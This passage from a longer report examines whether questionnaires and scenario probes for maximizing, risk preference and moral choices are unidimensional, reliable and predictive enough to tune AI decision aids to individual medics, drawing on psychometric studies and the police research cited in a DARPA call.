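The Decision Making Tendency Inventory has a statement closer to Simon's idea: "I stop at the first that works for me." Developers could turn that into an instruction for an AI, but it is hard to see what an AI should do differently for someone who agrees that decisions have pros and cons.

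### Whether maximizers are unhappy

The best-known finding about maximizers, that they are less happy than other people, also depends on the choice of scale. Diab and colleagues gave 191 students both the original scale and their own Maximizing Tendency Scale. Scores on the original correlated at −0.24 with life satisfaction and 0.24 with neuroticism (a tendency toward negative emotions). For the new scale, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.01. Regret correlated with both scales, at 0.45 for the original and 0.27 for the new one.

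Weinhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with 948 students, measuring the three parts with the short form by Nenkov and colleagues. The table gives the correlations they found.

| Score | Regret | Depression | Happiness | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, total | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Alternative search | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Decision difficulty | 0.29 | 0.21 | −0.20 | −0.16 |
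| High standards | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Maximizing Tendency Scale | 0.09 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

A researcher who used the original scale's total score would report that maximizers are somewhat more depressed. Using the Maximizing Tendency Scale with the same students, the researcher would report that maximizers are somewhat less depressed and more satisfied with life. Most of the link to poorer well-being comes from decision difficulty. All of these correlations are modest, and even the one of 0.30 explains only 9 percent of the variance. They also don't establish causation. Cheek and Schwartz suggest, for example, that optimism and self-esteem may lead people to want the best, rather than the other way around.

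The results for search are less consistent. Turner and colleagues found little relation between search and well-being. *The Short Maximization Inventory* (Ďuriník, Procházka and Cígler, 2018) cut the Turner inventory from 34 statements to 15 and found that people who search more have lower well-being.

Difficulty and regret are correlated partly because some items on the two scales are nearly the same. Turner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between their difficulty scale and a regret-based decision style. The difficulty scale includes "I often experience buyer's remorse", and the measure of the regret-based style includes a statement about worrying over past decisions. Someone who agrees with one will probably agree with the other, whether or not difficult decisions cause regret.

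In *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) pooled 683 results from 108 papers, covering 47,245 people. They took it as established that maximizers have lower well-being and looked for conditions that weaken or strengthen the relation. A sample that large gives a precise average, but if the scales measure different things, the average partly reflects which scales researchers used.

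Four of the 13 statements in the original scale are about difficulty in deciding, which an AI doesn't need to copy. If developers used the total score to set how long an AI searches, it would search longer on behalf of people who have trouble finding clothes they like.

### Comparing people across cultures and languages

Calling someone a maximizer usually means they score higher than other people. This comparison is fair only if people with the same tendency get the same expected score, whatever their culture or language. Foss (2019), in *Measurement invariance of maximizing tendency scales*, tested this with 6,013 people's answers to the original scale and the Maximizing Tendency Scale, drawn from 13 studies.

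The test treats each answer as a sum:

answer = baseline + loading × position + noise

A person's position is where they stand on the characteristic. If a statement's loading differs between two groups, the same difference in position changes answers by a different amount in each group. If the baseline differs, one group agrees with the statement more readily than the other, even at the same position.

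Foss found that the loadings differed between groups on both scales. In a second analysis using item response theory, six of the nine statements in the Maximizing Tendency Scale worked differently across groups, but the effect on the total score was small. Foss concluded that researchers may be able to use that total safely, but should be careful when comparing countries or cultures on either scale.

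*Measurement Invariance of the MTS and the MTS-7* (Foss and Dalal, 2019) compared 2,734 people from Western, industrialized, rich democracies with 508 from Chile, Singapore and Turkey. The loadings of the seven-statement version were similar in the two groups, but the baselines differed, so Foss and Dalal advise against comparing the groups' averages. They suggest that people in some societies may have fewer options, which would affect how they express a tendency to maximize. Translation may matter too, since Lai suspected that phrases such as "I never settle" are hard to put into other languages.

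Suppose two medics have the same tendency to maximize, but one scores 4.2 and the other 3.8 because people in their countries answer the questionnaire differently. Developers who compare both with an American average of 4.0 would set the first medic's AI to search more than usual and the second's to search less. They could avoid this by comparing each medic with people from the same country, if they have enough answers from that country.

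### Whether statistics or theory should decide

Rim's and Turner's teams relied largely on statistics to decide what maximizing is. They excluded high standards because these barely correlate with search and difficulty, and are associated with good rather than poor well-being. Turner and colleagues wrote new statements about standards, but answers to these were less consistent with one another than answers to the other statements. In an experiment by Rim and colleagues, search and difficulty predicted how much information students gathered before a gamble, while standards did not.

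Cheek and Schwartz reply that "maximizing" without wanting the best makes no sense. In their two-component model, a maximizer has both the goal of getting the best and the search strategy, whether or not the two are correlated across people. Similarly, a driver needs both good eyesight and knowledge of the traffic rules, even if people with good eyesight know the rules no better than anyone else.

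A component's link to well-being is a particularly poor reason to exclude it from the definition of maximizing. If researchers keep only the components that correlate with unhappiness, they are bound to find that maximizers are unhappy.

But theory hasn't settled the matter either. Dalal and colleagues, who also complained that earlier teams had relied mainly on statistics, went back to Simon for a definition. They concluded that maximizers are people who refuse to lower their standards, and that search is not part of maximizing. Cheek and Schwartz also started from Simon but concluded nearly the opposite, that maximizing includes search but not high standards. They still recommend Dalal and colleagues' seven statements for measuring the wish for the best. One of these is "No matter what I do, I have the highest standards for myself", which by Cheek and Schwartz's own argument a satisficer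 could also endorse.

There is strong statistical evidence that the original scale's total mixes several characteristics. Statistics can't settle which of them should be called "maximizing", but the name hardly matters for an AI. Developers need to know how good an option has to be and how widely to look, so they should measure these separately and leave out difficulty. DARPA's first premise, that an attribute is one thing, fails for maximizing as the original scale measures it. The premise is more plausible for standards or search alone, although the existing statements measure neither of them especially well.

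## How repeatable one person's score is

A questionnaire can measure a single characteristic and still not satisfy DARPA's second premise, that researchers can measure an attribute repeatably. Ortiz's score may differ between January and June even if Ortiz hasn't changed.

### True scores and errors

Psychologists treat every score as a sum:

observed score = true score + error

Ortiz's true score is the average Ortiz would get over endless repetitions of the same measurement. Ortiz has a true score even on a questionnaire that measures the wrong thing. Error is whatever moves a single score away from that average, such as a misread statement or a bad night's sleep.

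If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up to the variance of the observed scores. Reliability is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

Suppose five medics have true scores of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which have a variance of 2. If errors add a variance of 1, the reliability is 2/3, or 0.67. If the medics fill in the questionnaire twice, the expected correlation between the two sets of scores is also 0.67, because the sets share only the true scores.

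Reliability depends on who answers as well as on the questionnaire. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, notes that researchers use the word both for the size of the error and for the ratio above, and that one can change without the other. University students, for example, are more alike than the general population of the same age, so the same amount of error makes a questionnaire less reliable among students. Medics who went through the same selection and training may also be alike. With an error variance of 1, reliability is 0.67 if the variance of their true scores is 2 but 0.50 if it is 1, although the questionnaire is equally precise in both cases. A reliability estimated from the general public may therefore be too high for medics.

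### Alpha and retests

Nobody can repeat a measurement endlessly, so researchers estimate reliability in other ways. The cheapest is Cronbach's alpha, which needs only one sitting and is based on how closely the answers to different statements agree. If all *k* statements vary equally and their average correlation with one another is *m*, then

alpha = *k* × *m* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *m*)

Weinhardt and colleagues found an alpha of 0.71 for the original 13-statement Maximization Scale. Solving the formula for *m* gives an average correlation between statements of about 0.16. Thirteen weakly correlated statements can thus produce a respectable alpha, so alpha is not evidence that a scale measures one thing.

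Alpha also misses anything that affects a whole sitting. If Ortiz is irritable that day and all 13 answers shift in the same direction, they still agree with one another, so the mood counts as part of the true score.

A test-retest correlation, the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions, counts a passing mood as error, but it has weaknesses. People who remember and repeat their earlier answers raise it, while people who have really changed lower it. It also ignores any shift that everyone shares. If a training course raises every medic's score by one point, the correlation can still be perfect. The intraclass correlation, a related measure, can count such a shift as error. A test-retest correlation also misses errors that recur. A person who tends to agree with any statement in January will probably do so again in June, so the correlation won't count that tendency as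 error.

The alpha of the original scale also varies from sample to sample. Nenkov and colleagues found values from 0.54 to 0.75 in ten samples, averaging 0.70, and the more recent *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19* reports 0.68. Measuring standards, search and difficulty separately makes the scores easier to interpret but less reliable, because each part has only three to six statements. Nenkov and colleagues found average alphas between 0.60 and 0.62 for the three parts. Developers who want separate settings for how good an option must be and how widely to search would need longer questionnaires.

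### One person's score at a reliability of 0.71

The standard error of measurement is the typical size of the error in one person's score. In standard deviations of the observed scores, it is

√(1 − reliability) = √(1 − 0.71) = 0.54

So on the original Maximization Scale, the typical error in a person's score is more than half as large as the typical difference between a person's score and the average.

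Suppose Ortiz scores one standard deviation above average. The best estimate of Ortiz's true score is lower than that, because far more people have true scores near the average than far above it. A score of +1 is more likely to come from someone nearer the average with an upward error than from someone further up with a downward error. If true scores and errors follow bell curves, the best estimate is

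reliability × distance from the average = 0.71 × 1 = +0.71

Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage, because it moves a noisy estimate toward the population average. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √(0.71 × 0.29), or 0.45. A 95 percent range for Ortiz's true score therefore runs from −0.18 to +1.60, so Ortiz could be average or a strong maximizer.

In the scale's own units, the largest sample that Nenkov and colleagues used had an average of 3.88 and a standard deviation of 0.91. Ortiz's score would be 4.79 out of 7, with a range of about 3.7 to 5.3 for the true score.

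The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. Each row is about a person whose observed score is one standard deviation above average.

| Reliability | Standard error of measurement | Estimated true score | 95% range | Chance that the true score is below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87 | +0.25 | −0.60 to +1.10 | 28% |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | +0.60 | −0.36 to +1.56 | 11% |
| 0.71 | 0.54 | +0.71 | −0.18 to +1.60 | 6% |
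| 0.80 | 0.45 | +0.80 | +0.02 to +1.58 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | +0.90 | +0.31 to +1.49 | 0.1% |

Comparing two medics is harder still, because both scores contain error. The error in the difference between two scores is √2 times the error in one score, or 0.76 standard deviations. Hale's and Ortiz's scores would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to meet the usual standard, a less than 5 percent chance that error alone would produce so large a difference. Only about three in ten randomly chosen pairs of people differ by that much. If developers gave different AIs to the two people in any of the other seven pairs, they could not be confident that the people differed at all.

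### How many probes it takes

Asking more questions reduces error, because errors in different answers partly cancel. If a measurement becomes *n* times as long, the variance of the error in the average answer falls to 1/*n* of what it was, while the variance of the true scores stays the same. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

new reliability = *n* × old reliability / (1 + (*n* − 1) × old reliability)

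If 40 probes measure an attribute with a reliability of 0.80, 12 probes (0.3 times as many) would measure it with a reliability of 0.3 × 0.80 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.80), or about 0.55.

| Probes | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.55 |
| 40 | 0.80 |
| 90 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 0.95 |

A single choice is very weak evidence about a person, and the first few dozen probes bring most of the improvement, so the number of probes in the triage studies matters. Raising reliability from 0.80 to 0.90 takes another 50 probes, and each further step takes even more. By the same formula, the original Maximization Scale would need about 48 statements instead of 13 to reach 0.90.

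The formula assumes that the added probes are as good as the old ones and that their errors are independent. Written triage scenarios could easily break the second assumption. If Ortiz misunderstands how the scenarios describe blood loss, the same mistake will recur in all of them, and increasing the number of probes from 12 to 90 won't remove it.

### Strong effects that rank people poorly

Researchers who want to probe an attribute may turn to tasks that have worked well in experiments. In the Stroop task, for instance, people name the color in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names a different color, such as "red" in blue ink. A large replication project reproduced this effect in every attempt, so the task looks like an excellent measure of how well someone resists distraction.

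Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested whether such tasks also distinguish between individuals. They gave seven well-known tasks to about 150 students in three groups and repeated them three weeks later. The Stroop effect had an intraclass correlation of 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in another. A similar task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while other arrows point the opposite way, reached only 0.40 and 0.57, even though each student did 720 trials per session. Reliability was lowest, at zero, for the tendency to recognize a large letter faster than the small letters that make it up, although this effect was strong and similar in size in both sessions.

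The repeatability of a score depends partly on how much people differ. Experimenters want everyone to react in the same way, because an effect is easier to detect when people vary little around the average. But if people's true scores are nearly the same, even a small error can change how they rank. In the arrow task, researchers subtract each person's time on easy trials from their time on hard ones. In the first group, this difference had a standard error of 15 milliseconds, compared with 24 for the easy trials alone, but its reliability was 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the easy trials. People differ a good deal in overall speed, and the subtraction removes most of that variation but only some of the error.

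A strong group effect doesn't always mean poor reliability. Krajcsi shows that how easily researchers detect an average effect depends on the sum of the true variance and the error variance, while reliability depends on the ratio between them. Researchers therefore can't infer one from the other with certainty, and have to check reliability separately for each task.

The same applies to triage. If 95 percent of medics treat the casualty with the better odds in some scenario, their choices show clearly what medics prefer but can hardly distinguish Hale from Ortiz. The useful probes split medics, so their results would look messy in an experiment about the average medic.

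*Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues, against several earlier papers, that poor reliability can also weaken comparisons between groups. If medics and civilians differ by half a standard deviation in their true scores, the observed difference at a reliability of 0.40 is only 0.32 standard deviations (0.5 × √0.40), because measurement error spreads out the scores in both groups.

Researchers can often fix a task once they know the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes versions of these tasks that push people to process the conflicting information. Two of them gave reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials each. This suggests that some of the low reliability figures reflect tasks designed for another purpose, and that triage probes designed to distinguish between medics could be more reliable.

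### Retests of maximizing

There is little retest evidence for maximizing, even though researchers have published more than a dozen scales for it. The online catalogue entry for the nine-statement version, UBC Sauder's *Maximizing Tendency Scale (MTS)*, lists correlations with other measures but gives no retest figure.

In *Validation of the Maximizing Tendency Scale in a Spanish Nursing Population*, Tejeiro, Paramio and colleagues (2025) translated the seven-statement version of the scale into Spanish, gave it to 213 nurses in the province of Cádiz, and invited them to answer again two weeks later. The correlation between their scores on the two occasions was 0.89, which is high for such a short questionnaire. Nursing is also a profession close to that of a combat medic.

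However, only 16 percent of the nurses, about 34 people, took the retest. With so few, the 95 percent range for the correlation is roughly 0.79 to 0.94. Tejeiro and colleagues add that the nurses who came back may have been unusually conscientious, which could have raised the correlation. Some may also have remembered their first answers.

The paper also reports an intraclass correlation of 0.78 as evidence of stability, but this figure was probably not calculated from the retest. It is identical to the scale's alpha, and the type of intraclass correlation that Tejeiro and colleagues describe equals alpha when calculated across a questionnaire's statements. Its 95 percent range, 0.72 to 0.83, is also too narrow for 34 people but about right for 213.

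A retest correlation of 0.89 can exceed an alpha of 0.78 because alpha treats each person's individual reading of a statement as error, even when that reading stays the same. If Ortiz always takes "I never settle" to be about relationships, that answer will disagree with Ortiz's other six, but it will disagree in the same way two weeks later.

Because the questions in this version are mainly about standards, the result suggests that people describe their standards consistently over two weeks. It doesn't show how consistently they describe their search habits, or whether a medic's score would stay about the same after a year or a deployment.

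### Retests of risk preference

Researchers have much more evidence about risk preference, which they measure in three main ways. They ask people how willing they are to take risks, ask how often they do risky things such as smoking or gambling, or observe their choices in a task. In one task, people inflate a simulated balloon that pays more as it grows but may burst.

In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 39 measures of all three kinds to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36, and repeated the measures with 109 of them after six months. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data from 33 long-running surveys with 579,114 respondents. Their figures are estimates of reliability that exclude real change over time. The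 ranges in the table are 95 percent intervals.

| How researchers measure risk preference | Average retest correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Pooled reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.68 (0.64 to 0.72) | 0.61 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Reported frequency of risky activities | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.77) | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) |
| Choices in tasks | 0.46 (0.29 to 0.63) | 0.25 (0.17 to 0.34) |

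People's self-descriptions are more repeatable than their behavior in tasks. This is a problem for tuning an AI from scenario choices, which resemble tasks more than self-descriptions. At a reliability of 0.25, someone who scores one standard deviation above average has a 28 percent chance of having a true score below average.

The two studies' results differ most for tasks. Frey and colleagues tested people for a whole day in a laboratory, while large surveys usually have time only for short tasks, which may explain much of the difference. Self-descriptions could also be improved. Most of the survey measures of willingness and frequency consist of a single question, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several questions were considerably more reliable.

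The averages also combine activities with very different reliabilities. Among the frequency measures, reliability ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. People know whether they smoke and usually continue to, but how often they have occasion to take ethical risks may change over time.

The most encouraging result comes from combining measures. Frey and colleagues calculated a general factor of risk preference, a single score based on what the 39 measures have in common. Its retest correlation was 0.85, higher than that of almost any single measure. The retest included 109 people, which gives a 95 percent range of about 0.79 to 0.90. So a repeatable score for risk preference seems possible if people complete many questionnaires. But the general factor mainly reflects what people report about themselves, and hardly reflects their behavior in the tasks.

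Combining measures doesn't always help. Frey and colleagues also found a factor shared by several kinds of lottery choice, but it was not much more stable than the individual lotteries. Averaging cancels errors that are specific to each task, but not influences that affect all the lotteries on one day, such as a person's mood or the strategy they happen to adopt.

A stable group average also doesn't mean that individuals are stable. In the laboratory experiment in *Temporal stability of risk preference measures*, the group took about as much risk on the second occasion as on the first, but individuals changed. If Hale becomes more cautious and Ortiz becomes less cautious by the same amount, the medics' average stays the same, but both of their AIs are out of date.

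### The same kidney question, ten times

Moral choices are closer to triage. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such questions, and people could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the questions harder to recognize. The larger of two studies analyzed the answers of 52 people.

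When nearly everyone chose the same patient, people gave their own usual answer more than 99 percent of the time on average. Three questions divided the participants, and on these people departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. In one of them, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited 5 years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited 3. (The patients also differed in weight, working hours and whether an elderly relative depended on them.) Participants chose the first patient 53 percent of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated question.

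This measure of stability makes people look more consistent than they are, because it cannot fall below 50 percent. Someone who chose 20 answers by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average. A person who gives their usual answer 86 percent of the time will give the same answer on two random occasions only about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On the divisive questions, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. They also changed their minds more often when they gave the two patients similar priority, judging by their other answers. These close cases matter most for tuning and reveal the most about where Ortiz draws the line between one choice and the other, but they also produce the noisiest answers.

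Boerstler and colleagues then asked how well one session predicts another. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predicted choices for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of the pairs, compared with 73 percent for models of two different people. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed on 89 percent. Agreement was below 100 percent even with perfectly consistent answers because one session contains too few questions to determine the rule exactly.

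So people resembled their earlier selves only about 6 percentage points more than they resembled a stranger. The real gap is probably larger. The researchers compared different people using models fitted to all of each person's sessions, but compared people with themselves using single-session models, which are noisier, and noise tends to lower agreement. The participants were few and mostly American, and they had nothing at stake. Practicing medics might be steadier because they have rules and experience to rely on, but researchers would need to retest medics to find out.

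### Telling noise from change

When Ortiz's score drops between January and June, either the measurement was noisy or Ortiz changed. Two measurements aren't enough to tell which. A retest correlation of 0.60 could mean that the questionnaire is poor and nobody changed, or that it is excellent and people changed a lot.

A third measurement can separate them under some assumptions. Suppose the reliability is the same each time, errors on different occasions are unrelated, and people change step by step, so that where they go next depends only on where they are now. Each observed correlation is then the reliability multiplied by the correlation between the true scores. Write *s*₁₂ for the correlation between true scores on the first and second occasions, and *s*₂₃ for the second and third:

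*r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁₂

*r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂₃

*r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

reliability = *r*₁₂ × *r*₂₃ / *r*₁₃

Noise lowers the correlation between two years' scores by the same factor however far apart the years are, while changes in true scores lower it more as the gap grows. Suppose researchers test two groups of medics once a year for three years, and in both groups scores from neighboring years correlate at 0.60. In one group, the first and third years also correlate at 0.60, so the reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.60, or 0.60, and the true scores haven't changed order. In the other, the first and third years correlate at only 0.40, so the reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.40, or 0.90, and the true scores correlate at just 0.67 from one year to the next.

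Bagaïni and colleagues used a more flexible version of this idea, the Meta-analytic Stability and Change model. It predicts the correlation between two measurements *t* years apart as

*r* = reliability × (1 − *c* × (1 − *d*ᵗ))

Here *c* is the share of the true differences between people that can change, and *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much of that changeable part persists from one year to the next. For example, if reliability is 0.61, *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.8, the predicted correlation is 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten. It never falls below about 0.30, because half of the true differences are permanent.

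In the surveys, correlations for self-reports started fairly high and fell considerably over the years, while correlations for tasks started low and fell less. The problem with the tasks is therefore mainly noise, while self-reports are affected by both noise and change.

If a person's scores differ only because of noise, developers should use more probes and average the new answers with the old ones. If the person has changed, developers should measure again and give the old answers less weight or none. Suppose Ortiz scores +1.0 in January and +0.2 in June on a scale with a reliability of 0.71. If Ortiz hasn't changed, the best estimate starts from the average of the two scores, +0.6. By the Spearman-Brown formula, two measurements together have a reliability of 0.83, so the estimate is 0.83 × 0.6, or +0.50. If Ortiz has changed so much that the January score no longer matters, the estimate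 is 0.71 × 0.2, or +0.14. An AI set to +0.50 would treat Ortiz as a moderate maximizer, while one set to +0.14 would treat Ortiz as close to average.

If developers mistake noise for real change in a medic, they will keep resetting the AI to each new score, and its behavior will shift for no reason. If they instead treat real change as noise and average scores over years, the AI will no longer match the medic. Age gives some indication of whether to expect change. Bagaïni and colleagues found that retest correlations for stated willingness to take risks were highest in middle age, so young medics may need measuring more often.

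If the goal is to measure Ortiz's lasting tendency, moods and other influences that last a day or so are noise that more probes on the same day won't remove. Suppose the variance of lasting differences between medics is 1, day-to-day fluctuations add 0.25, and the remaining error adds another 0.25 with 40 probes. The table shows how reliably different plans measure the lasting differences.

| Plan | Total probes | Reliability |
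|---|---|---|
| 40 probes on one day | 40 | 0.67 |
| 80 probes on one day | 80 | 0.73 |
| Unlimited probes on one day | Unlimited | 0.80 |
| 10 probes on each of four days | 40 | 0.76 |
| 20 probes on each of four days | 80 | 0.84 |

Spreading 40 probes over four days works better here than asking twice as many on one day. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, which tested more than 250 people over several days, similarly concluded that stable, trait-like scores may require more than one session, even though reliability rose with the number of trials. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) takes the same approach to kidney allocation, asking people repeatedly over time so that a model learns their settled views instead of a passing judgment.

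Neither remedy will make a person decisive when they have no preference. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some of their participants may have been indifferent between two patients with similar claims. If Ortiz is indifferent between two casualties, more probes will only show more precisely that Ortiz chooses each about half the time, and measuring again next year may show the same. The choice still matters to the casualties, so the AI would need to base it on something other than Ortiz's preferences.

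## Whether the score predicts what the person chooses

DARPA's third premise is that the score predicts what the person chooses. Retests can't show that, because a measure can be stable without being predictive. Ortiz's shoe size hardly changes from year to year, but it doesn't help predict which casualty Ortiz will treat first, and the same could be true of a maximizing score.

### What makes a score valid

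Psychologists call a score valid if it measures the trait it is named for and supports the use people make of it. One kind of evidence is that the score agrees with other measures, as when two maximizing questionnaires rank people in the same order. Another is that it predicts behavior. A score can have either kind without the other. For example, two questionnaires about high standards will agree closely even if people's standards don't affect how long they search.

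In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a theory linking it to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. They called this theory a nomological network. Researchers test the theory and the questionnaire together by checking whether the predicted links appear. Diab and colleagues complained that Schwartz and colleagues had not presented a clear network for maximizing. Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter standard in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). By their definition, a questionnaire measures maximizing only if such a tendency exists and differences in it cause differences in the answers. Correlations alone can't establish this, because something else may cause both the answers and the behavior.

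Developers don't always need the causal claim to tune an AI. If years of service predicted Ortiz's choices, developers could use that number without believing that it measures a decision style. This is safe only for the kinds of decisions researchers have tested it on, since a correlation may disappear in new circumstances. Even a real tendency is of little use for tuning if rules or training determine what people do.

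### The police study in DARPA's call

DARPA's 2025 call for research cites a single study on maximizing and satisficing. In *Police Perfection*, Shortland, Thompson and Alison (2020) tested 96 senior British police officers with an average of about 17 years' service. The officers filled in the 34-statement Maximization Inventory by Turner and colleagues, then listened to recordings about three police and two military emergencies. They made two decisions in each emergency, ten in all, choosing each time between acting to improve the situation and holding back to prevent further harm. Either option could turn out badly, which makes these decisions similar to the ones DARPA has in mind.

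Shortland and colleagues expected maximizers to find the decisions harder, take longer and hold back more often. The table shows how much each outcome changes, on average, when an officer's maximizing score is one standard deviation (17 points) higher, after allowing for age, gender, experience and a few other factors. The p-value is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none exists, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

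| Outcome | Average | Change with a higher maximizing score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt difficulty, in points | 15.0 | +1.2 | 0.005 |
| Seconds to take in the situation | 22.0 | +0.2 | 0.93 |
| Seconds to choose | 9.9 | +0.4 | 0.70 |
| Seconds to confirm the choice | 4.5 | +0.8 | 0.13 |
| Choices to act, out of ten | 4.5 | −0.02 | 0.76 |

Maximizing predicted only how hard the decisions felt, which rose by 0.070 points for each point on the scale. This link is partly circular because 12 of the scale's 34 statements are themselves about difficulty in deciding, such as "I am usually worried about making a wrong decision". Military service was a better predictor of speed. Officers who had served took about 7 seconds longer to assess the situation and about 6 seconds less to decide.

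Suppose developers build AIs for two of these officers, a strong maximizer and a strong satisficer. The results for the whole sample give the developers no reason to make the two AIs choose differently. The score might still help them decide when each AI should offer help, because an officer who finds decisions hard may welcome more of it.

The study doesn't prove that maximizing has no effect on choices, because ten choices may reveal too little about an officer. The number of choices to act had a standard deviation of 1.53. If every officer had the same 45 percent chance of acting in every decision, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.45 × 0.55), or 1.57. The totals therefore show no clear sign that the officers differed. Some differences could still exist, because chance would produce a smaller spread if one option was much more popular in some of the decisions.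 But if the officers didn't differ, no questionnaire could predict which of them would act more often, and an AI set to the group's average would match them about as well as a tuned one.

Maximizing was linked to choice among the 40 officers with military experience, whose choice score fell by 0.027 for each point of maximizing (p < 0.001). But the analysis included each officer's total ten times, once per decision, as if there were 400 officers. Counting each officer once would raise the p-value to roughly 0.08. Shortland and colleagues also examined six outcomes in three groupings of officers, so one or two links could easily arise by chance.

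It isn't clear whether maximizers are more or less likely to act. In their methods section, Shortland and colleagues define the outcome score as the number of choices to act, but in their results they treat it as a tendency to avoid acting. Developers therefore would not know whether to make a maximizer's AI bolder or more cautious. Either way, the effect would be small, because a one-standard-deviation difference in maximizing changes about 0.4 choices in ten.

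### The same question in other groups

Later results are inconsistent. In *Military maximizers*, Shortland, Alison and Thompson (2020) tested 287 military personnel. High maximizers took longer to choose and found the decisions harder.

Shortland, McGarry and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, gave the same ten decisions to 398 people in the United States and scored the parts of the questionnaire separately. People who scored higher on difficulty in deciding chose to act slightly more often (a correlation of 0.21). The correlation between search and choosing to act was only 0.07, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of this size. Developers could use the difficulty score to predict choices if other groups show the same link, but it would explain only about 4 percent of the variance in how often people choose to act.

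The best evidence that maximizing predicts choices in emergencies comes from Spain. Tejeiro, Alison and colleagues (2023), in *‘Let’s be careful out there’*, gave 420 students at a police college the seven-statement Maximizing Tendency Scale, which has no statements about difficulty. The students then read three scenarios. In one, a guard with orders to stay at a checkpoint hears of a possible fight at a shopping center five minutes away. The guard can go or wait, and students who choose to wait get more information after about 30 seconds.

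High scorers waited longer (p = 0.018) but did not find the decisions harder, the reverse of the British result. The effect was small. Students who scored one standard deviation higher acted about 0.08 steps later, where each step brings one new piece of information. Values made more difference. Students who said they would protect a civilian's life whatever the consequences acted about 0.25 steps earlier than others, and those whose values favored waiting, such as avoiding blame, acted about 0.3 steps later. However, the students rated their values just before reading the scenarios, and doing so may have influenced their decisions.

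### Shopping, card games and jobs

Evidence from everyday decisions is more favorable. Diab and colleagues gave 191 students five imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to buy a suitable car in the wrong color or visit more dealers. The answers had correlations of 0.14 to 0.32 with scores on the researchers' own Maximizing Tendency Scale, and 0.09 to 0.24 with scores on the original Maximization Scale.

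These figures are for single choices, and a total over several choices is easier to predict. If *k* choices vary equally and correlate with one another at *m* on average, the correlation between the questionnaire and their total is

(sum of the separate correlations) / √(*k* + *k* × (*k* − 1) × *m*)

For the Maximizing Tendency Scale, the five correlations add up to 1.15 and *m* is 0.155, so the total would correlate with the scale at 1.15 / √8.1, or about 0.40. That is respectable for a short questionnaire, but an AI making one decision for Hale has to rely on the weaker correlation for that kind of decision.

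The students also only said what they would do, and the options they chose from resembled the questionnaire. One option was to visit more stores "to see if you might like something else better." Diab and colleagues also asked about real decisions, such as how much the students had searched before buying a car or choosing a college. These reports correlated with the new scale at 0.21 and with the original at 0.08, but they depend on memory and on how people like to see themselves.

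Rim and colleagues observed behavior directly by letting students draw as many cards as they liked from two decks before choosing which deck to play. Those with the highest totals could win $50. Among the 124 students in the analysis, the number of draws correlated at 0.32 with the search part of the original Maximization Scale and at 0.28 with the difficulty part. The correlation was only 0.05 for the Maximizing Tendency Scale, which had done better in the imaginary dilemmas. Developers who want to know how long an AI should search would therefore do better to ask about search than to use a general maximizing score. However, the students filled in the questionnaires after the game, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done.

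The best-known study of real outcomes, *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* by Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, followed 548 students from 11 colleges and universities through their final year as they looked for jobs. In the fall, the students answered 11 of the original scale's statements. Among those who had accepted jobs by May, the higher-scoring half earned an average of $44,515, compared with $37,085 for the lower-scoring half.

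Part of that gap arose because men and students at top universities scored higher on maximizing and also earned more. After allowing for these and other differences, Iyengar and colleagues found that each additional point on the nine-point scale went with $2,630 more in salary. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a gap of roughly $4,500 between the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the students. Including the maximizing score raised the share of salary variance explained by 4 percentage points. The salary figures cover fewer than 130 students, but they suggest that the score predicted an important outcome months later.

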